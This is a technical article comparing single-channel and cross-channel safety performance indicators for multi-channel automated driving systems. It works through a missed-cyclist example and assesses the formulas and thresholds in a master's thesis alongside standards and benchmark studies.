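# Single-channel and cross-channel safety indicators for automated driving: which failures each kind can detect

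## Channels, safety indicators and the failures they are meant to reveal

A channel is a complete chain of sensors and software that turns raw measurements into a path and a speed for an automated vehicle. Some vehicles run two or more channels side by side. To judge whether a vehicle is safe, engineers compute safety indicators, which are numbers drawn from the channels' data that should stay within a set limit. Single-channel indicators use data from only one channel, for instance to check whether its plan stays steady from moment to moment. Cross-channel indicators compare channels, for instance to check whether they report the same objects. The two kinds detect different failures, and there are some that neither detects.

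### What a channel contains, and why a vehicle may have several

Every channel starts from sensors such as cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024) describe what the channel's software does next in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*. Localization finds the position of the ego vehicle, the vehicle whose safety is in question. Perception picks out the cars, people and other objects nearby, and prediction estimates where each of them will go. The results make up the channel's world model, which motion planning uses to choose a planned trajectory, the path and speed for the next few seconds. The channels all share steering and acceleration hardware that lies outside them, so the vehicle needs a rule for arbitration, the choice of which channel's trajectory to follow.

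Extra channels usually serve as backups in case one fails. BMW's design has three channels. Selva Kumar (2024), in *Continuous Improvement of Driving Automation*, a master's thesis at TU Delft with NXP, observes that most vehicles leave the second channel idle until the first one fails, and argues for running both all the time. No ground truth is available while the car is driving, so it is useful to compare one channel's output with another's. Different channels can also suit different conditions, and a manufacturer can try out a new channel alongside a proven one.

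Much of this depends on the channels being different. Two copies of the same software behind the same sensors would tend to make the same mistakes at the same time. Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, gives one channel only cameras and the other only radar and lidar, and each channel builds its own world model.

Fu and colleagues had no test car with several channels, so they ran three driving systems separately through the same simulated drives, in clear weather and with a script controlling the car. In one drive, a cyclist quickly crossed the car's path. Baidu's Apollo, the most capable of the three, detected the bicycle only after it had crossed. A version of Autoware.Auto for parking tracked the bicycle from the moment it reached the crossroads. Apollo used only lidar to detect objects in the simulation, so the result is a poor guide to its best performance, but it still shows a weaker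 system detecting a bicycle that a stronger one missed during the crossing.

The example throughout is a simplified version of that drive. A car with two channels, A and B, nears a junction that a cyclist is about to cross. In one case channel A misses the cyclist and channel B detects them. In the other case both channels miss the cyclist, which is a shared failure because all channels give the same wrong output at the same time.

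### Faults and functional insufficiencies

Channel A can miss the cyclist for two quite different reasons, and the car industry has a separate standard for each.

ISO 26262 covers faults. FAME's *Fault* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded dictionary of automated driving, follows that standard in defining a fault as an abnormal condition in hardware or software that can cause a failure. A fault may be permanent or come and go. If a software deadlock freezes A's perception just before the junction, A misses the cyclist because of a fault.

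ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, the limits of a system that is working as built. Suppose that A's lidar works and its software runs as written, but the detector recognizes a fast-crossing bicycle too late. ISO (2022) divides such limits into gaps in the specification, where the designers did not say what the system should do, and performance insufficiencies, where the technology is not good enough. Either kind appears only under a triggering condition. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes.

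Engineers have long had tools for handling faults, such as watchdog monitors and error-correcting memory. A functional insufficiency may trigger none of these, because every component is working as designed. Functional insufficiencies were also more common than faults in the Californian road-test records that Fu and colleagues examined. Most of the interest in comparing channels comes from the need to detect insufficiencies that these tools miss. Here, "failure" means any wrong output of a channel, whether a fault or a functional insufficiency caused it.

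A second channel also affects whether a functional insufficiency can lead to hazardous behaviour on its own. ISO calls an insufficiency single-point if it leads directly to such behaviour and multiple-point if it does so only in combination with others, and notes that the system's architecture determines which applies. If A misses the cyclist, that is enough to cause a collision in a car with one channel, but in a car that can hand control to B, something must also go wrong in B or in the arbitration.

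Both standards are under revision. The current edition of ISO 26262 dates from 2018, and comments on a working draft of its successor, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, closed on 3 March 2026. ISO 21448 is still in its first edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). Its revision began on 14 October 2025, according to the German standards body's project entry, DIN's *Road vehicles*.

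### Sixteen kinds of wrong output

The causes of failures are hard to identify from outside a vehicle, so Fu and colleagues classified wrong outputs instead. They read California's 2021 reports of disengagements (occasions when automated driving ended and a human took over) and watched 32 road-test videos, just over ten hours of driving by nine makes of system. Many videos showed both the street and the car's display, so the researchers could compare the two. They identified 16 kinds of wrong output in four groups. The last group concerns the operational design domain, the conditions for which a system is designed.

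| Group | Wrong output | Yardstick | Typical timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1. Wrong position of the ego vehicle | Ground truth | Sporadic or long |
| | 2. Wrong map | Ground truth | Long |
| | 3. Missed object | Ground truth | Sporadic or long |
| | 4. Ghost object (nothing is there) | Ground truth | Sporadic or long |
| | 5. Wrong position, orientation or size of an object | Ground truth | Sporadic or long |
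| | 6. Wrong classification of an object | Ground truth | Sporadic or long |
| | 7. Wrong drivable space | Ground truth | Sporadic or long |
| | 8. Wrong predicted path of an object | Ground truth | Sporadic |
| Traffic rule | 9. Misread sign, light, lane marking or traffic operator | Traffic rule | Sporadic or long |
| | 10. Breach of a rule, such as right of way | Traffic rule | Sporadic or long |
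| Motion plan | 11. Counter-intuitive plan | Human intuition | Sporadic |
| | 12. Indeterminate plan | Human intuition | Sporadic |
| | 13. Unsafe planned trajectory | Human intuition | Sporadic or long |
| Operating conditions | 14. Wrong weather classification | Ground truth | Long |
| | 15. Wrong road classification | Ground truth | Long |
| | 16. Wrong traffic classification | Ground truth | Long |

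One wrong output can lead to another. After A misses the cyclist (number 3), its planner will draw a path straight through the junction (number 13), even though the planner is working correctly. Fu and colleagues give a less obvious example, in which a system that misjudges the weather may keep relying on its cameras in bad light.

The timing column also matters for detection. If the cyclist intermittently disappears from A's world model, comparing the model with the previous one can reveal the failure. If A never registers the cyclist, its successive world models look consistent, so this comparison misses the failure.

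### What makes a number a safety performance indicator

The term "safety performance indicator", or SPI, comes from UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products. The standard calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough for a particular use in particular surroundings. The argument is a tree in which a broad claim at the top rests on narrower claims, and the lowest claims rest on evidence. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes UL 4600 as a complement to the two ISO standards, which it describes as insufficient on their own for highly automated vehicles.

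An SPI checks whether a claim in that tree still holds. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines it as a measured metric and a threshold, where comparing the two must bear on a specific claim. Under this definition, a camera's 1% miss rate is not an SPI by itself, because whether 1% is good enough depends on the other sensors and on where the car drives. When the metric crosses the threshold, the claim is false, and this is called a threshold violation. The third edition of UL 4600, published on 17 March 2023, added a more precise definition for one preferred form of SPI, according to UL (2023).

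An ordinary performance metric, or key performance indicator, is not tied to a safety claim. Koopman and Kane give the example of smooth cornering, which passengers like but which may have little to do with crashes.

Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, point out that a violation of a safety performance indicator (SPI) means the associated claim is false, but that a claim can also be false without any violation. The absence of violations is therefore weak evidence that the claim is true. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) presents a numerical method in which this absence can still raise confidence in the claim.

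Engineers often cannot measure the quantity they most want to know. A car cannot count the cyclists it has missed, because it would have to detect them first. In *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) encounter the same problem with pedestrians at a crosswalk. They suggest stand-ins, such as estimates of the perception model's uncertainty, or the weather and the vehicle's speed.

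### Single-channel and cross-channel indicators

A vehicle with several channels can have two kinds of safety indicators. A single-channel indicator uses only one channel's present and past data. A cross-channel indicator compares data from two or more channels.

Selva Kumar's thesis explicitly sorts its indicators this way. The top claim of its safety case is that the ego vehicle gets from A to B safely. Beneath it are four claims: the channels locate the vehicle accurately, detect objects accurately, predict the objects' motion correctly and generate a safe trajectory. Thirteen metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, support these claims.

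The thesis labels three metrics single-channel. They score the smoothness of the vehicle's recent motion, the smoothness of its planned trajectory, and how well a channel's new plan matches its earlier ones. The thesis labels ten others cross-channel. Four of these compare what the channels report about the ego vehicle: its position, its orientation and, by two methods, its planned trajectory. Five compare the objects in the channels' world models by number, position, orientation, area and predicted path. The tenth checks whether objects moved as predicted. Its label looks wrong, because the thesis describes a calculation that compares a channel's earlier predictions with the positions that the same channel reports later. That makes it a single-channel indicator, so there are really four single-channel indicators and nine cross-channel ones.

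Some of the thirteen indicators would also have trouble meeting Koopman and Kane's test. The object count has no threshold, and the thesis lists none for the smoothness of past motion. Smoothness in general is close to Koopman and Kane's example of a metric that is *not* an SPI. Selva Kumar justifies including it by arguing that hard braking and sudden swerves can signal risky driving and make the car less predictable to others. That is plausible, but smoothness is less closely tied to safety than a missed object is.

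The claims about accuracy pose a more serious difficulty, because the cross-channel metrics measure only agreement between channels. When A misses the cyclist and B does not, the object counts differ, and the planned trajectories probably differ too. The disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which channel is at fault, since B's cyclist could be a ghost object. A's own plan may still be smooth and steady, in which case its single-channel indicators would not reveal the error. When both channels miss the cyclist, they agree that the junction is empty, and no violation is recorded even though the claim that they detect objects accurately is false.

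The thirteen metrics do not directly measure eight of the sixteen wrong outputs in the inventory: wrong maps, object classes and drivable space, both traffic-rule failures, and all three misjudged operating conditions. Some could still show up indirectly, for example when one channel plans to stop at a red light and the other does not.

### Precision and recall

Two ratios describe how well an indicator detects failures. Precision is the share of its alarms that are right, and recall is the share of real failures that it catches:

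precision = true alarms / (true alarms + false alarms)

recall = true alarms / (true alarms + missed failures)

Suppose a channel misses 50 cyclists over a long test, and an indicator raises 40 alarms, of which 30 are each for a different missed cyclist and 10 are false. Its precision is 30/40, or 75%, and its recall is 30/50, or 60%. A stricter limit usually catches more of the missed cyclists but also raises more false alarms. Selva Kumar set the limits in the thesis by hand while observing simulated drives, and warns that a different driving system or environment may need different ones.

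Recall is the harder of the two to establish, because it requires knowing which failures the indicator missed. ISO notes that a complete and true description of a scene can exist only in simulation. On a real road, sensors and human observers both give a partial picture, so if they all overlook a cyclist, that failure is not counted.

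## Indicators computed within one channel

A single-channel indicator works in any automated car, including one whose backup channel is idle. It can test whether the car's motion is smooth, whether the channel's outputs fit its own earlier ones, and whether the planned trajectory avoids the objects in the channel's world model. These tests detect change or contradiction inside the channel, so they miss an error that stays constant and is consistent with everything else in the channel.

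### Smoothness of the driven and planned path

Acceleration is how fast velocity changes, and jerk is how fast acceleration changes. Braking hard but evenly produces a large negative acceleration, and stabbing at the brake pedal produces a large jerk as well.

Selva Kumar calculates acceleration and jerk from positions. One score uses the ego vehicle's recent positions as reported by the channel, and another uses the positions in its planned trajectory. Dividing each change in position by the time it took gives velocity, and repeating the step gives acceleration and then jerk. This makes the score for past motion sensitive to sudden localization errors as well as to rough driving. At ten updates a second, the rate in the thesis, a 10 cm jump in the reported position produces a calculated acceleration of 10 m/s², about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road. A steady error, such as always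 placing the car one metre too far left, has no such effect because it cancels out when one position is subtracted from the next.

The score first squeezes each raw value s into the range from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve whose steepness depends on a constant w:

NV(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s·w))

It then combines the results for the two directions of acceleration and for jerk:

comfort score = 1 − [ (NV(forward acceleration) + NV(sideways acceleration)) / 2 + NV(jerk) ] / 2

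Smooth motion should score close to 1, and the thesis sets the limit for planned paths at 0.8. However, the printed formula gives a car moving at constant speed on a straight road a score of 0.5, which violates the threshold, because acceleration and jerk are zero and every NV is 0.5. Changing w does not help, because s·w is still zero. If w is positive, braking even raises the score, since a negative s pushes NV below 0.5. Elsewhere the thesis treats a score of 0.8 or more as a sign that the car is holding its speed, so the software probably used a different formula. Ignoring the sign of s and replacing NV with 2·NV − 1 would correct the formula and give perfectly smooth motion a score of 1.

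Research benchmarks usually use pass or fail. In NAVSIM, which scores planned trajectories on recorded drives, a plan passes if its acceleration and jerk stay within fixed bounds (*MORE*, 2026). The second version of NAVSIM also joins the plan to the car's recorded past motion before checking it, which tests the transition between the two, according to *CodeWAM* (2026). Selva Kumar scores past and planned motion separately, so both scores could miss an abrupt change at the point where a new plan takes over.

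Pass-or-fail limits can be too loose to distinguish between plans. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that plans failed NAVSIM's comfort check in only 0.14% of evaluations. They also tested the planner Plan-R1 before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a planner by rewarding high scores. Its peak jerk rose after training, but its comfort result showed no clear change in traffic that did not react to the car.

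The same experiments show why it is worth scoring the plan as well as the car's resulting motion. A controller turns the plan into steering and braking, and it smooths out much of the roughness. For the planner ReCogDrive-2B, reinforcement learning raised the average peak acceleration in the plans from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the simulated car's peak forward acceleration rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². An indicator based on past motion alone would have missed most of the increase in the plans.

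At the junction, smoothness does not reliably indicate whether channel A has detected the cyclist. If A never detects the cyclist, it drives straight through and scores as well as it would on an empty road. If A detects them late and brakes hard, the score drops, although braking is by then the right response. A channel that makes an emergency stop when a child runs into the road gets the same low score, even though it has made no mistake.

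To avoid such false alarms, NAVSIM's second version does not penalize a plan if the human driver in the recording broke the same rule (*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, 2026). A car driving itself on a public road has no human driver to compare with, so an engineer has to look at the car's recording to tell a justified stop from an unjustified one.

### Consistency between successive plans

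A channel makes a new plan many times a second, and each plan should mostly repeat the last one. *Don't Shake the Wheel* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2025) explains why plans sometimes change too much. Many recent planners use only the current sensor frame, so a briefly hidden object can change the plan. Many also generate several candidate trajectories and pick the one with the highest score. When two candidates have nearly equal scores, the planner can switch back and forth between them, which makes the car waver.

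Selva Kumar's plan-consistency indicator keeps up to ten earlier plans from a channel and compares the newest plan with each of them where they overlap, giving older plans less weight. It measures how far apart two plans are using the discrete Fréchet distance, written fd. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, and each can go at any speed or pause but not turn back, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end.

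For paths made of separate points, a computer finds that length by filling in a grid. Let d(i, j) be the distance between point i on one path and point j on the other. Each cell then records the shortest leash that gets the walker to i and the dog to j:

c(i, j) = max { d(i, j), min [ c(i−1, j), c(i−1, j−1), c(i, j−1) ] }

The first cell is simply d(1, 1), and the last one is fd. The score is

plan consistency = 1 / (1 + fd)

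and the thesis sets its limit at 0.7. Solving 1/(1 + fd) = 0.7 gives fd ≈ 0.43, so with distances in metres an alarm means that plans have moved apart by more than about 43 cm.

Suppose an earlier plan runs straight ahead through points 0, 5, 10 and 15 m away. A new plan has the same points, shifted sideways by 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 m. The best pairing matches each point with its counterpart, and the largest distance between paired points is 0.5 m. The score is 1/1.5, or about 0.67, which is just below the limit.

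This indicator is good at catching flickering detections. When channel A sees the cyclist, it plans to stop before the junction. If it loses the cyclist in the next update, it plans to drive on, and the new plan might end 12 m further along the road over the same few seconds. The leash must then be at least 12 m long, so the score for that pair of plans falls to 1/13 or lower. If the cyclist keeps appearing and disappearing, the score stays low.

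If A never detects the cyclist, every plan goes straight through the cyclist's position and the score is close to 1. Slow drift can also go undetected, because a plan that shifts sideways by 3 cm at each update moves 3 m in ten seconds but differs from the oldest of ten stored plans by only 30 cm.

The Fréchet distance has a blind spot of its own, which is timing. Because the walker and the dog can each choose their speed, two plans that follow the same line to the same end look nearly identical even if one brakes early and the other late. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by comparing positions at the same future moments. For plans issued half a second apart, their measure, called churn, is the average gap at seven shared moments:

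churn = (1/7) × Σ | earlier plan's position at moment k − later plan's position at moment k |, for k = 1 to 7

One of their simulations shows a dangerous fault in a planner called Qwen-Drive that only such a comparison would reveal. The car followed each plan exactly for half a second, and then the planner made a new one. After reinforcement learning, 83% of the plans included a slowdown. But in 196 of 287 scenes, every new plan raised the speed that the previous plan had set for the same moment, and the average change was about 2.2 m/s. At one junction, the planner kept replacing a planned slowdown with a higher speed until the car left the road, though each plan looked cautious on its own.

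Inconsistent plans are not always worse plans, though. NAVSIM's second version checks whether successive plans produce similar motion, in a measure called extended comfort. Zhu and colleagues compared four planners trained to imitate human drivers with versions of the same planners after reinforcement learning. On original recorded scenes from NAVSIM's hard test set, the scores changed as follows (1 is best):

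| Planner | Staying on the drivable area | Consistency between plans |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.827 → 0.907 | 0.764 → 0.329 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.842 → 0.911 | 0.769 → 0.204 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.887 → 0.940 | 0.813 → 0.342 |
| NoRD | 0.651 → 0.836 | 0.604 → 0.653 |

Three of the four became better at staying on the road but much less consistent. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) reports a similar result for another planner. Extra training raised its overall score on hard scenes from 50.80 to 56.13 out of 100, but extended comfort on the simulated continuations of those scenes fell from 70.6 to 32.3. After such an update, a manufacturer could see many more violations of a consistency indicator even though the car drives better in other respects.

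The limit therefore has to suit the planner. *ActWorld-JEPA* (2026) reports that a recent planner's successive plans differed by 1.04 m at a horizon of four seconds and 1.60 m at six seconds, the best result among the methods compared. These figures use a different measure from the Fréchet distance, so they are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a limit of 43 cm would be strict for plans several seconds long.

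False alarms occur here too when the plan changes for a good reason, for example when a cyclist comes out from behind a parked van and the plan should change immediately. In the thesis, violations occurred mostly at red lights for one channel and during turns for the other.

### Predictions that did or did not come true

A channel can check its predictions about other road users a moment after making them. Selva Kumar's prediction-validation score does this at every update:

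prediction validation = N1 / N2

N2 is the number of objects that the channel detected in the previous update, and N1 is the number of those objects that are now where the channel predicted. The limit is 0.5. This is a single-channel score, although the thesis labels it cross-channel.

The score detects wrong predictions and objects that disappear, but it depends heavily on how busy the road is. If the cyclist is the only object near the junction and A loses track of the cyclist, the score drops to 0/1 and raises an alarm. If A is also correctly tracking three cars, the score is 3/4 and the lost cyclist goes unnoticed.

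Wrong predictions are hard to catch because the checks are so close together. Updates in the thesis come every tenth of a second, and a cyclist riding at 5 m/s covers half a metre in that time. Even if A predicted that the cyclist would stop instantly, its prediction would be off by only that much at the next check. The thesis counts a prediction as wrong if the object deviates "significantly" from it, but doesn't give a distance.

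Another problem is that the formula leaves out new objects, because N2 includes only objects from the previous update. According to the text of the thesis, an object that appears without warning counts as a miss. If a cyclist suddenly appears in the middle of the junction, that is a strong sign that A detected them late, but the formula as printed would not count it.

The most common false alarm comes from objects that leave the sensors' view. After the ego vehicle passes a parked car, the channel no longer detects the car at its predicted position because the car is out of view. The thesis attributes this score's violations on all six of its simulated routes to many objects leaving view at once. A better version of the score would exclude objects that were predicted to leave view.

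Predictions also get worse for ordinary reasons. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, found that prediction errors in three sets of recorded drives switched between a low level in routine traffic and a high level in dense traffic, when something blocked the view, or during abrupt manoeuvres. The chance of a switch from one step to the next ranged from 0.15 for lines of cars on a highway to 0.91 in areas full of pedestrians. A fixed limit on the error would keep raising alarms in the city, even when the predictor was working as well as it ever does there.

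Guo and Su's monitor looks instead for a lasting change in the pattern of errors. It splits them into blocks, measures how much each block differs from normal driving (D), and keeps a running total:

W(now) = max { 0, W(before) + D − ζ }

The constant ζ offsets ordinary variation, so the total grows only when the errors stay unusual. The monitor raises an alarm when the total passes a set limit. A higher limit reduces false alarms but slows detection. When tuned to catch 95% of real changes, the monitor raised false alarms on 24% of normal highway data and 39% of normal data from unstructured city traffic. The best earlier method tested had rates of 36% and 51%.

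The channel's own confidence might give a quicker warning. Schubert and colleagues suggest using uncertainty estimates, which can come from running several versions of a perception model and measuring how far they disagree. For prediction, however, Guo and Su warn that a predictor's accuracy can collapse while its forecasts still look plausible and its estimated uncertainty does not rise.

Another check compares two successive predictions for the same future moment, without waiting to see what the object does. *Training Trajectory Predictors Without Ground-Truth Data* (2025) calls the distance between the two predictions the absolute consistency error. If A predicts that the cyclist will be in the car's lane in three seconds, and a moment later predicts that they will have stopped at the kerb by then, at least one prediction is wrong.

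Such jumps can spread to the plan. In simulations reported in *Closing the Loop* (2025), predictions that switched between behaviours made one planner drive jerkily, while another planner, designed to prepare for several possible futures, was less affected. One bad prediction can therefore trigger all the indicators described so far, so engineers should not count the alarms as separate evidence.

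Many wrong predictions also do no harm. If the cyclist has already crossed and is riding away, an error in A's prediction of their next turn hardly matters. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor that works out how much a prediction error would affect the ego vehicle's plan and raises an alarm only if the error is harmful. These alarms are more closely tied to a safety claim than a count of wrong predictions is.

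### Testing the plan against the channel's own world model

A collision test follows the planned trajectory forward through the channel's world model to check whether the car is about to hit something, which neither smoothness nor consistency measures.

A common measure is time to collision, the time left before two road users collide if both keep their current paths and speeds. When one car follows another, it is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a car 20 m behind another and closing at 5 m/s has a time to collision of four seconds. NAVSIM fails a plan if this time falls below a set limit. For crossing paths, the thesis's software also uses post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and the other reaching it.

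Suppose the car is 30 m from the point where its path crosses the cyclist's and is travelling at 10 m/s. The cyclist is 15 m from that point, riding at 5 m/s. Both will reach it in three seconds, which is the time to collision. If the cyclist were 20 m away, the cyclist would arrive one second after the car, and the post-encroachment time would be about one second (ignoring the length of the car and the bicycle).

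Selva Kumar's software runs this test on every channel's plan in every channel's world model. Only the runs that test a channel's plan in its own world model are single-channel. The result is a safety score that helps to choose which channel drives. The thesis does not count this score as an SPI or include it among the thirteen metrics, because it is used for arbitration and is not tied to a claim in the safety case.

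Time to collision can be misleading when both vehicles are moving at the same speed. If two cars travel at 30 m/s with 5 m between them, the time to collision is infinite because the gap is not closing, yet the car behind would have almost no time to react if the one in front braked. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) addresses this by setting minimum distances ahead and to the side. As described in *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023), RSS calculates these distances from the motion of both vehicles and from assumptions about how hard each can brake and accelerate. If a plan would violate one of them, the system intervenes, for example by braking.

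The RSS guarantee holds if all vehicles follow the same rules, which Hanselaar and colleagues consider unlikely while people drive some of them. They add that complex surroundings can require responses that simple distance rules do not allow.

The more serious limit of any test of this design, whatever its formula, is that it uses A's own world model. The test catches the error if A has the cyclist in its world model and still plans to drive through them, but it passes the same plan if A has missed the cyclist. Hanselaar and colleagues list errors in the world model as "undetectable" for a monitor that relies on that same world model. A steady localization error can go undetected for the same reason. If A places the car and everything around it one metre too far left, the distances between them are still correct, so the test does not detect that the car is off its lane.

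Late detection falls between timely detection and no detection. A car travelling at 10 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop, plus another 5 m if it takes half a second to respond. If A first registers the cyclist when they are 12 m ahead, the test rightly rejects the plan to drive on, but braking can no longer prevent the collision. The indicator is still useful as a record of a near miss or a crash, but it comes too late to protect the cyclist.

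False alarms come from errors in the world model and from crude assumptions about motion. A ghost object in the world model can make a safe plan appear unsafe. In one of Selva Kumar's simulated drives, the predicted path of an oncoming vehicle lined up with the ego vehicle's plan while the ego vehicle was turning, and the safety score fell although no collision was coming.

Some recent driving models produce a written explanation with each trajectory, so another possible check is whether the two match. If the explanation describes a lane change but the trajectory turns into the kerb, the model has made an error. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) tested for such mismatches in 150 examples from Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5.

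A third of the explanations were judged unsound, mostly because they relied on something that the camera images did not support. Among the 100 sound explanations, 26 did not match the trajectory. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe (27%), compared with two of the 74 that matched (3%). The numbers are small, but a mismatch seems to be a useful warning sign. Yu and colleagues' automatic monitor caught most of the unsafe mismatches but also raised many false alarms. It would not help if the model failed to detect a cyclist, because the explanation would not mention the cyclist and a plan to drive straight on would match it.

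## Indicators that compare channels

If channel A fails to detect a cyclist, its plan stays smooth and steady and hits nothing in its own world model. Detecting the error requires information from outside A, which channel B can supply in two ways. A similarity score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the two channels agree on a quantity such as the car's position. A risk cross-check tests one channel's planned trajectory for collisions in the other channel's world model.

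### Nine similarity scores and what their limits mean

The table gives the formulas and limits for Selva Kumar's nine similarity scores. Here d is the distance between the positions that two channels report, θ is the angle between two headings (at most 180°), and fd is the Fréchet distance, which the thesis also uses to compare a channel's successive plans. The last column gives the physical equivalent of each limit, with distances in metres.

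| Quantity compared | Score | Limit | Alarm when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego position | 1 / (1 + d) | 0.6 | positions are over 0.67 m apart |
| Ego heading | 1 − θ/180° | 0.8 | headings differ by over 36° |
| Ego planned trajectory, point by point | weighted average of 1 / (1 + d) | 0.6 | a constant gap exceeds 0.67 m |
| Ego planned path, as a whole | 1 / (1 + fd) | 0.5 | the leash exceeds 1 m |
| Object count | 1 / (1 + difference in count) | none | – |
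| Object position | average of 1 / (1 + d) | 0.5 | a typical gap exceeds 1 m |
| Object heading | average of 1 − θ/180° | 0.6 | headings typically differ by over 72° |
| Object area | average of smaller area / larger area | 0.6 | one area is typically over 1.67 times the other |
| Object predicted path | weighted average of 1 / (1 + d) | 0.6 | a constant gap exceeds 0.67 m |

The position limit is sensible. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has a margin of 85 cm on each side, and a disagreement of 67 cm is most of that.

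The heading limit is much looser. The thesis justifies it on the grounds that a larger difference could mean the channels estimate completely different headings for the car, but far smaller errors are dangerous. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a 5° heading error drifts almost 90 cm sideways every second, yet a 5° disagreement still scores 0.97.

### Sudden jumps and constant offsets

The thesis also tracks how much the position score fluctuates, using the variance of its last five values:

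moving variance = (1/4) × Σ (score − mean of the five scores)²

Five scores cover half a second, and the limit is 0.05. If four of the scores are 1, the fifth must fall below 0.5 to cross that limit, which requires a jump of more than a metre. Selva Kumar treats a violation as a sign of inconsistent localization, in which the car's reported position jumps about in at least one channel.

A constant offset has no effect on the variance. If A always places the car 2 m to the left of where B places it, every score is 1/3 and the variance is zero. The position score raises an alarm in that case, but neither indicator detects a constant offset of 50 cm, because it scores 0.67 every time.

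A large offset even masks later jumps. Once the channels are 2 m apart, the scores stay between 0 and 1/3 as the gap widens, so the variance of five such scores cannot exceed 0.033. This indicator then cannot detect a further jump, however large, unless it brings the channels closer together.

Neither indicator responds if both channels are wrong by the same amount, which can easily happen if they share a sensor. For example, if a satellite receiver gives both channels a position one metre too far left, their positions still agree.

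### Objects without a partner

The software first matches objects in A's world model to objects in B's by pairing those that lie within a set distance of each other. It then compares the position, heading, area and predicted path of the two objects in each pair and averages the results.

A missed object has no partner, so none of the four averages include it. If A misses the cyclist but tracks three cars as well as B does, the averages cover only the cars and stay close to 1. Only the object count reflects the miss, with a score of 0.5 for three objects against four. The thesis sets no limit for the count because a missing or extra object is not necessarily dangerous, as with a litter bin on the pavement. Without a limit, however, the most direct sign of a missed cyclist triggers no alarm.

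Errors can also cancel in the count. If A misses the cyclist but reports a ghost object, both channels have four objects and the score is 1. The counts can also match when each channel misses a different object. In one case that Hanselaar and colleagues simulated, one world model lacks a pedestrian in the car's lane and the other lacks a vehicle in the next lane, so each contains a single object. A miss in one channel and a ghost in the other increase the difference between the counts, because the miss lowers one count and the ghost raises the other.

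If neither channel reports any objects, the thesis sets all five object scores to 1. This is right for an empty road, but two channels blinded by the same fog also score 1. Recording no score in such moments would at least stop them from raising the long-term average. When only one channel reports objects, the four averages are undefined because there are no pairs to average.

If the pairing distance were one metre or less, every pair would score at least 0.5 for position and the limit could never be crossed. The thesis reports violations, so its pairing distance must be longer, but a longer distance makes wrong matches more likely in a crowd. When two pedestrians pass each other half a metre apart, each pedestrian in one channel may be paired with the other pedestrian in the second channel, and their headings and predicted paths will then appear to conflict.

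The position score is an average, so it doesn't fall as more objects with the same discrepancy are added. If the channels differ by 30 cm on every object, the score is 0.77 whether there are three objects or thirty. Selva Kumar's reason for choosing a lenient position limit, that many small discrepancies might together cause a large fall in the score, therefore doesn't hold. Averaging can also hide a single large error. If the channels differ by 10 cm on nine objects and by 3 m on a tenth, which could be a cyclist, the score is still high, at 0.84.

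The area score uses the outline of each object as seen from above. For corner points (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), the area is

area = ½ × | Σ (xᵢ · yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ · xᵢ₊₁) |

where the last corner connects back to the first. This score can catch an error that Fu and colleagues observed in simulation, where Apollo overestimated the size of the vehicle in front and Autoware.Auto got it right. However, it ignores shape. A box measuring 2 m by 4 m has the same area as one measuring 1 m by 8 m, so the two score 1.

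### Comparing planned trajectories

Two channels may disagree about objects without planning to do anything different. Comparing their plans shows whether the disagreement affects the driving. The point-by-point score gives the most weight to the near future, where there is least time to correct a mistake:

trajectory similarity = Σ [ wₙ / (1 + dₙ) ] / Σ wₙ, with wₙ = 0.95ⁿ⁻¹

Here dₙ is the gap between the two plans at point n. Each weight is 5% lower than the one before, so the fifteenth point counts about half as much as the first.

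Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s and is 30 m from the cyclist's path. A has missed the cyclist and plans to continue at the same speed. B plans to brake at 2 m/s², which would stop the car after 25 m. With points half a second apart, the comparison over the next three seconds looks like this:

| Time ahead | A's plan | B's plan | Gap | 1 / (1 + gap) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 5 m | 4.75 m | 0.25 m | 0.80 | 1.00 |
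| 1.0 s | 10 m | 9 m | 1 m | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 1.5 s | 15 m | 12.75 m | 2.25 m | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| 2.0 s | 20 m | 16 m | 4 m | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| 2.5 s | 25 m | 18.75 m | 6.25 m | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| 3.0 s | 30 m | 21 m | 9 m | 0.10 | 0.77 |

The weighted average is 0.36, well below the limit of 0.6. The disagreement is clear three seconds before the car would reach the cyclist, although the plans barely differ in the first half-second.

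The score covers only the period for which both channels have a plan. When comparing an object's predicted paths, the software instead extends the shorter prediction to the length of the longer one, so part of that comparison uses motion that one channel did not predict.

The second comparison of plans uses the Fréchet distance between the whole paths. In the example, the ends of the paths are 9 m apart, so the Fréchet distance is 9 m and the score is 0.1, against a limit of 0.5.

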